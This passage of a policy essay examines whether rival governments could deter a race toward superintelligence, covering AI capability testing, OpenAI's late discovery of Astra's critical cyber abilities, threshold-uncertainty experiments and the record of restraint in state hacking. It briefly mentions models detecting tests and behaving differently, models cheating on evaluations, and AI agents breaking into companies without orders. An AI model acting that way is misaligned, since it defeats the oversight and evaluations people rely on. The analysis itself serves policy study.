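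The armistice tried to cap military strength by letting both sides replace worn-out weapons piece for piece but not bring in more, and it put neutral inspectors at ports of entry. The UN Command accused the North of bringing in new weapons and evading the inspectors. In 1957 the Command announced that it would no longer keep to the cap, and American nuclear weapons arrived in South Korea the following year. The cap had lasted four years, while the line between the two armies is still in place.

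## Whether a threshold would be seen before it is crossed

Even if AI progress contains a natural break, rivals cannot stop there unless both recognise it in time. A pilot over Korea could see the Yalu before he reached it, but an AI developer may learn that a model has a dangerous ability only after training it.

A president who orders a nuclear strike knows beforehand that he is crossing a line, and everyone else knows soon afterwards. The Soviet Union did not announce its first atomic test in August 1949, but an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from it within a week. A newly trained AI model leaves no such trace, and even its developer may not yet know what it can do.

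### Why developers find out late

Developers can guess at a model's abilities in advance, but they can't test them until the model exists, and testing takes time. To measure a model's time horizon, METR connects it to software that gives it tools, adjusts the setup using practice tasks, and runs it on each main task six times. Staff then check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough computation to finish. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR can't test every model. In May 2026 it had no figures for three recent models, including GPT-5.5.

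A test result can also go out of date, because later training and better tools can make the same model more capable, as MIRI warned. Testing one version of the model with one set of tools doesn't measure the danger from the best version and tools that anyone later puts together.

Tests can also understate what a model can already do. A model that could complete a task 39 per cent of the time would still fail all six attempts about one time in 20. That success rate would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. METR's overall estimates don't depend on any single task, but a government worried about one kind of attack might care about only a few tasks. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

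### The discovery of Astra's abilities

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra shows how late a developer can find out. In February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

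OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, from expert assessments and tests over the previous few days. By then, its staff were already working with Astra. The company paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

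Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI cited Astra's results and the July attack on Hugging Face as the reasons. It also said it began monitoring every use of Astra with tools only after 7 August.

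OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Astra did well again, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it succeeded at both. OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations two days after the announcement, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*.

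This worked fairly well for managing a release. OpenAI acted on the possibility of danger without waiting for proof, and it settled the question before the public had the model. But if a treaty had banned building a Critical model, OpenAI would have broken it before 7 August without knowing, and would have needed another 25 days to be confident that it had.

Foreign governments also learned of this because OpenAI chose to publish it. A company that expected sabotage in response would have good reason to keep quiet. Outsiders had even less chance of assessing one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) describes it as an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated High. The attack suggests that a rating is a rough guide to what many copies of a model might do together. It doesn't prove the High rating wrong,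 since hundreds of agents took part and the Critical level concerns well-defended targets.

### When the tests run out

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails some of METR's tasks. In January, METR (2026) reported that 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer, and in March, METR (2026) noted that none took more than 30 hours. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, its horizon is clearly long, but the results cannot show how long. The estimate then depends heavily on the curve METR fits to the data. For recent models, other reasonable curves would lower the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent.

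On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It did not publish results from longer tasks until 20 November. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they roughly tripled between those dates, and METR's chart, the best-known measure of AI progress, could not reliably show the increase. Two governments that had agreed on a 20-hour limit could not have reliably told from the chart whether either was complying.

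The new tasks have raised this ceiling. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. If three people each attempt a 40-hour task, METR has to pay for 120 hours of skilled work to learn how hard one task is. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their results that the abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

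### What a rival can see

A foreign government has to judge a model with less information than its developer has. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that MAIM requires the United States and China to watch each other's progress, and that both are likely to do it badly. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much, and satellites cannot photograph it. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took far less money and infrastructure to develop than its American rivals. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. However, DeepSeek had published R1's base model a month earlier, so part of the problem was that too few people were paying attention.

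Arnold expects other difficulties too. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, and Chinese spies would have to follow them all. A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies can report it, and a government might spread false information to make its programme look less advanced. Spying can also raise tensions, because a spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it first.

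A government with poor information may attack the wrong project. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence. Suppose Washington thinks missing a real bid would be 20 times as bad as attacking a harmless project. It would then do best to attack whenever it put the chance of a real bid above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. About 95 per cent of the targets it attacked at that level of confidence would be harmless. China could work this out, which would give it a reason to attack first.

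Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would be tempted to attack early if they could not see each other's progress well, and that MAIM's inspections and agreed escalation steps would make this less likely. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not give either government a better view of the other's laboratories. But a threat to attack at some threshold depends more than most policies on seeing the threshold. If a recursion took only weeks, the inspections would have to be in place before it began.

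### Cooperating to avoid an unknown danger

Governments might still hold back if they all feared a catastrophe and knew only roughly where it began. Economists have tested this idea in games about climate change, where countries share an interest in staying below a dangerous level of warming. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips in total, every member lost €15. The students announced how many chips they planned to buy, then chose how many to buy.

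Eight of the ten groups that played this version reached 150. Another ten groups faced a loss of anywhere from €10 to €20, and all ten avoided it. The other 20 groups, half of which also faced an uncertain loss, knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200. A computerised wheel picked the number after they had bought their chips. Sixteen of the 20 bought so few chips that they were certain to lose the money. The other four had at least an 80 per cent chance of losing it, and all four did.

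The students had a sensible reason to stop buying. When the threshold is 150 and the group has 149 chips, one student can save €15 by spending €1. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from that, plus the €0.05 that each member receives for every chip. Few people will spend €1 to get back €0.20, even though the ten members together would get back €2. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when countries know where the threshold is, the danger of crossing it enforces their agreement. The danger is much less effective at this when they don't know.

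Barrett and Dannenberg then tried narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). The table's first and last rows appear to come from the same groups as in the earlier study.

| Threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least as many as they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
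| 150 | Up to €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

Cooperation largely collapsed once an extra chip was worth less to its buyer than it cost. For cooperation to hold, the students would have needed to know the threshold to within about 5 per cent either way, and nobody can locate a dangerous level of AI capability that precisely.

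Better tests might narrow the uncertainty as the danger gets closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six people contribute money over ten rounds towards a threshold that could be anywhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. With a threshold of $120, the average, 30 per cent of the groups given no news would have been safe, compared with 40 per cent of those given the vaguer news and 70 per cent of those given the more precise news. There were only ten groups of each kind, so even the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the more precise news contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe, though this came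 to $22 of each person's $40.

Governments have some advantages over these students. They can inspect each other and punish cheating, and with two main rivals instead of ten, each would bear more of the harm it caused. The loss would also be much larger. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, if the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, an extra chip would have been worth €1.55 even if the threshold could have been anywhere between 100 and 200. Leaders who really believed that AI could kill everyone might therefore hold back without knowing exactly where the danger began, though the experiments did not test stakes that high.

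But no student could gain by taking the group past the threshold, whereas a government might hope to dominate its rivals by building superintelligence first. A generous student could also make up for a selfish one, because the chips were added together, but if one country trains a dangerous model, another country's restraint doesn't undo that. The students also knew the odds, which governments don't know for AI. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that uncertainty did particularly severe damage when players didn't know the probabilities either. The games are therefore a good reason to doubt that fear of an unknown threshold will be enough, though they can't show how often governments would fail. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate more to avoid an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold at all.

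### Margins, forecasts and pauses

If two governments set a limit well below the danger, the margin would have to cover how much models improve between tests, how much later training and tools add, and how wrong the tests might be. Suppose the danger begins at a time horizon of 160 hours. If horizons double every four months and inspectors test that often, a model's horizon could double between tests. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Better tools might add another factor of two, though this is only a guess. The limit would then have to be an eighth of the dangerous level, or 20 hours, and AI would reach that limit a year before becoming dangerous.

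Barrett and Dannenberg's students could also have chosen a safe margin. A group that bought 200 chips could not lose, yet only about a third of the students with an unknown threshold even proposed buying that many. With an agreed margin, everyone knows where to stop, but a country that goes slightly past it will probably come to no harm, so governments have to create a penalty themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend something like the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricts trade with countries that don't take part.

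Experts want thresholds to allow for uncertainty but disagree about what should happen when one is crossed. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, surveyed 166 people from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024. Of 98 statements, respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. One of the most divisive statements was that a capability threshold should determine whether a developer pauses. Respondents from companies were less likely than others to agree that the limits of current tests make such thresholds hard to set. The survey did not cover whether thresholds were a good idea.

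Forecasts could give governments notice before a training run begins. OpenAI gave some advance notice in June 2025, when it published its plans for biological risks while its models were still approaching the High level. Developers could show that their forecasts are reliable by filing them with an outside body before each run and letting it publish the results. This would take many runs, since ten correct forecasts in a row would be consistent with a method that fails a quarter of the time. Even forecasters with a good record might miss a natural break, because they mostly extend past trends. A sharper break would be a better place to stop, but they would be less likely to predict it.

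Pauses at set intervals require less foresight. A developer could train for eight weeks, test for two, and continue only if the results were acceptable. Testing would take up a fifth of its time, and an ability that appeared a week after one test could go unnoticed for another seven weeks. The experts surveyed supported testing at regular intervals. OpenAI's two-week pause in August shows that a leading company can stop, but the pause came after an accident rather than on a schedule, and OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays".

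A second team could check whether tests during a pause can be trusted by spending several months trying to get stronger performance from the same model with better tools. If its results seldom exceeded the first team's by more than the safety margin, the margin would be wide enough. The pauses would be giving false reassurance if the second team often found dangerous abilities the first had missed.

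A similar exercise could test what rivals can see. Government analysts could estimate what an American company's unreleased models can do, using only public and commercial information, and the company could check the estimates against its own records. If the estimates were poor, the analysts would have little reason to trust their estimates of a Chinese company's models.

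## Whether restraint can last without a line: cyber operations

Two governments that can't see a threshold in time might still hold back out of caution. Cyber operations are a good place to look for such restraint because rivals have broken into each other's computers for decades without agreeing on where to stop. No state is publicly known to have caused a blackout in the United States by hacking, but foreign intruders have reached the systems that control American utilities.

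### The same access serves spying and attack

Whether intruders want to steal a power company's files or cut off the power, they first have to get into its network, learn the layout and avoid notice. Buchanan (2017), in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, explains why governments can't leave this preparation until a war starts. They can build a missile at home and move it when they need it, but a cyber weapon that does serious, targeted damage usually has to fit one particular system, so its makers need access to that system well in advance. A government that wants even the option of attacking in a future war therefore has to break in during peacetime.

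A victim that discovers the intruder has to guess its purpose. The victim may think an attack is coming and strike first, or may decide the rival is only planning for contingencies. Buchanan expects the guess to depend partly on how much the victim trusts the intruder and how critical the network is. Enthoven could propose separate nuclear and conventional forces so that an enemy could tell them apart. But hackers can't offer that reassurance, because they can easily turn spying software into a weapon, as a scholarly roundtable on the book at ISSF notes.

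Some intruders break into a rival's network to defend their own. In an extract from the book, Buchanan describes how the US National Security Agency (NSA) broke into five computers used by a group of Chinese hackers. It found their new tools and information about their future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials, which allowed American defenders to prepare. If the hackers had discovered the NSA on their machines, they would have had little reason to believe that it only wanted to protect American networks. Buchanan compares this with stationing troops in a rival's territory to watch for an attack, which would be an invasion whatever its purpose. Governments tolerate spying more readily than invasion, but a spy in a network can quickly start doing damage.

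Spies can also do damage by mistake. Edward Snowden, who leaked many of the NSA's files, said that a botched spying operation caused Syria's 2012 internet outage. Buchanan told Defense One (2017) that it was hard to know whether this was true, but that the chance of such an accident makes any intrusion seem more threatening. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, worries in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that malware might accidentally spread from non-nuclear systems to nuclear-related ones. A government might then wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack.

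### Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon

American officials nevertheless sort Chinese hacking campaigns by purpose, and they regard Salt Typhoon as espionage. According to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*, the group broke into telephone companies including Verizon and AT&T and recorded calls by "very senior" American political figures. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that the group had apparently reached the email of congressional staff too. In August a bipartisan House report tied the campaign to equipment and network links that three Chinese state carriers had kept in the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*).

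American officials say Volt Typhoon is preparing for a future conflict. IANS's *China remains most persistent cyber threat to American civilian infrastructure* reports that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, told Congress in January 2026 that China's strategy was built on "pre-positioning", which means getting into critical systems and staying hidden until a crisis. According to an article on SoylentNews, Robert Lee said that during 2025 Volt Typhoon had got inside the systems that control utilities' industrial processes, and that nothing it took was useful as intellectual property. Lee runs Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, so he has some commercial interest in the threat. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* quotes another CISA official, Chris Butera, who said in October 2026 that hackers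 affiliated with Beijing aimed to disrupt critical functions "at a future time of their choosing".

Much of this reasoning infers the intruders' purpose from where they are. A telephone company carries calls worth listening to, while the controls of a water pump hold little that a spy would want. The inference is sensible, but someone inside a telephone network might also be able to shut it down. And even if China is preparing for a war, it may not have decided to start one. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the infrastructure intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an indirect admission and a warning, though China publicly denies responsibility. If the Americans were right, China was using the intrusions to deter the United States, much as Hendrycks and Khoja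 want states to use the threat of sabotage.

Exposure has not stopped Volt Typhoon. In December 2023 the FBI disrupted a network of hacked routers that the group used to hide its activity. The group had already begun building a replacement, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). It used the new network to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks, according to Kapko's *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (2026). The researchers who revealed the new network on 28 October 2026 thought the concentration of targets in Hawaii, California and Texas reflected preparations to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. They also warned that they had not seen all of the group's activity, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's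 Silent Train network* (2026).

### A legal line at the damage

International lawyers mostly draw the line according to the damage an operation causes. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding guide written by experts at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Spying in peacetime is not illegal in itself, though the method may be. The experts disagreed about whether crashing a major stock exchange, without physical damage, could amount to an armed attack. *You can’t cyber in here, this is the War Room!* (Kliem, 2017) finds a growing consensus among scholars that effects should decide such questions, but rejects it.

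Governments have adopted a similar rule. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a set of voluntary norms. Under one of them, states should not, contrary to their legal obligations, intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public. An intruder who stays in a power company's network for five years without disrupting anything has done neither, so China could deny that Volt Typhoon had broken this norm even if it admitted everything else.

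So the intruder can get in, learn the controls and wait, and only the final command crosses the line. A victim that waits until then to respond will already have lost its electricity. Its best threat, war, may also be much weaker by then, because it can deter a blackout in peacetime but matters much less to a government that has already decided to fight. American officials fear that Volt Typhoon would act in such a crisis.

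The line is unclear even for attacks that do serious damage. NATO has declared that a cyberattack on one member could trigger its collective defence clause, but according to the European Leadership Network, the alliance has apparently had no serious discussion of how severe the attack would have to be. Farrell and Glaser (2017), in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*, suggest a norm against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including limited ones. Under that norm, governments would not have to argue about scale, but they would still have to decide whether breaking into a system and waiting counted as an attack.

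### Whether people react to the weapon or the damage

A line based on effects assumes that people care mainly about how much damage an attack does. Farrell and Glaser give the example of an adversary who causes a flood by undermining a dam. The victim suffers equally whether the adversary used a bomb or a computer, so it could reasonably reply with either. But Farrell and Glaser doubt that only effects matter. If people see cyberattacks as a separate category, answering one with missiles may look like a dangerous escalation even if the missiles do no more harm.

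Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this with a survey experiment, which they describe on the political science site Good Authority. Almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through an online labour market, each read about an attack on critical infrastructure in the United States. They varied the type of attack (a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack) and the severity of its consequences, then asked what retaliation people would support. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 per cent were willing to answer a cyberattack with airstrikes, compared with 55 per cent for an airstrike and 62 per cent for a nuclear attack.

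The means of attack therefore mattered even when the number of deaths was similar. The size of the effect is less certain, because only some of the respondents read each version. If they were split into six equal groups, about 180 people read each version. With groups of that size, chance would be unlikely to produce the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks, but it could easily produce the 7-point gap between conventional and nuclear attacks.

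Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may be unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, since none has. Cyberattackers are also harder to identify, and deaths from a failed water supply would come days later, without an explosion. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study, describes the reason for restraint as unclear, because people have similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism. It adds that the scale of a cyberattack seems to affect support for retaliation, so people probably respond to both the means of attack and the damage.

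Governments have been cautious too. Kreps and Schneider report that in war games, American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to answer it with military force. Healey and Jervis (2020) found only one main publicly known case of an armed response to hacking, an Israeli strike on a building used by a Hamas hacking cell. Israel gave a warning first, so the building was empty.

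A firebreak does seem to exist between hacking and physical force, but it may restrain the victim more than the intruder. A government that expects its rival to answer hacking only with sanctions, prosecutions or more hacking can hack a great deal without fearing a military response.

### Why nobody has cut off America's power

Hendrycks and Khoja give the American power grid as an example of deterrence without a precise line. They think vague threats of nuclear retaliation have helped to protect it. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy was similarly vague. It said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include major non-nuclear attacks on infrastructure.

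The grid's record supports this argument only if somebody would otherwise have attacked the grid. Suppose that without deterrence the chance of an attack were 20 per cent a year. The chance of twenty years without an attack would then be only about 1 per cent, so something was probably holding rivals back. But if the chance of an attack were 3 per cent a year, because nobody had much to gain from a blackout in peacetime, there would be a 54 per cent chance of twenty quiet years even without deterrence.

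Attacks on other countries give a little evidence about whether American strength protects the American grid. Russian hackers caused a blackout in 2015 in Ukraine, which had no nuclear weapons and was not in NATO. This fits the view that American strength matters. In December 2025, however, hackers attacked the power grid in Poland, a NATO member. The cybersecurity firm Dragos blamed a group that overlaps with a unit of Russian military intelligence. Polish officials said that the electricity stayed on, but the attackers seem to have been willing to take some risk with an alliance whose threshold for responding was vague.

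The nuclear part of the American threat may have contributed little to rivals' restraint. Kreps and Schneider concluded that Americans would consider a nuclear response to a cyberattack excessive, which makes the threat hard to believe. But a rival that caused a blackout would still have to worry about conventional strikes and economic retaliation.

### Agreed competition

In 2018 Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett proposed a theory, which they call "agreed competition", of why rivals hack each other constantly but avoid the worst attacks. They adapted it from Kahn's idea of an "agreed battle", in which both sides accept limits, perhaps without saying so. In agreed competition, states tacitly accept that they will keep competing through cyber operations but stop short of effects equivalent to an armed attack. Under this theory, intrusions below that limit are a normal part of the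 competition, and rivals learn from them what the other side will tolerate.

Hacking might even reduce the pressure to use force. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation*, conclude from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer governments a way out of a crisis. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off airstrikes and the United States carried out cyberattacks on Iran instead. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a survey of 800 people in which about 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent preferred minor diplomatic or economic measures, and 18 per cent preferred a more escalatory response. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) reports that academic studies have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation.

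Critics can read the same record as evidence of what happens without a line lower down. Moving from a utility's office computers to its control systems is a small step, and the victim may not notice any harm. These conditions suit salami tactics, and China may not be the only country that has used such tactics. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid, which Trump denied.

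The United States and China once tried to draw a lower line. In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. The following year the security company FireEye reported that Chinese intrusions had fallen, though the decline had started before the agreement. In November 2018 a senior NSA official said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. Because the agreement permitted ordinary spying, investigators had to work out both who had taken the information and what they wanted it for.

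Agreed competition is a plausible explanation for the lack of catastrophic attacks, but "agreed" is too strong for what happens below that level. The United States has not accepted Volt Typhoon's presence in its utilities. It has publicly condemned the group and disrupted one of the group's networks, but the group has continued to operate.

### Vague threats against an AI project

The cyber record gives some support to the idea that a vague threat could deter the worst uses of AI. Rivals that avoid causing blackouts might also avoid using AI to cripple each other's economies, even without knowing exactly what would bring a military response. But vague threats have not done much to prevent lesser attacks, and governments have kept hacking each other whenever they thought it was worth the risk.

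Training an advanced AI model is more like a network intrusion than a blackout. It happens mostly out of sight, has innocent explanations, and gives a government abilities that it may never use. A threat that applied only to the final harm would not cover this preparation. A defender who finds an intruder can often remove it, at least for a while, but a government that discovered a rival's superintelligence might have no comparable remedy.

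MAIM would also rely on activities that rivals have failed to limit. Hendrycks and Khoja write that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI development, and that preparing to disrupt its technology is their job even when the stakes are low. The cyber record supports them. But suppose a Chinese engineer found an American intruder in the system that cools a data centre. She could not tell whether the intruder meant to watch a training run or wreck it, or even whether a government had sent it, since AI agents have broken into companies without orders. Her superiors might reasonably assume that the American government had sent it to wreck the run.

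Even the restraint over blackouts has had a fairly easy test. The Atlantic Council essay *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises*, from the Biden years, noted that there had been no experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between nuclear-armed peers. Healey and Jervis argue that hacking may relieve tension in calm periods but make a serious crisis worse. If each government believed that the other was about to gain complete dominance through its AI project, the race itself would be a serious crisis.
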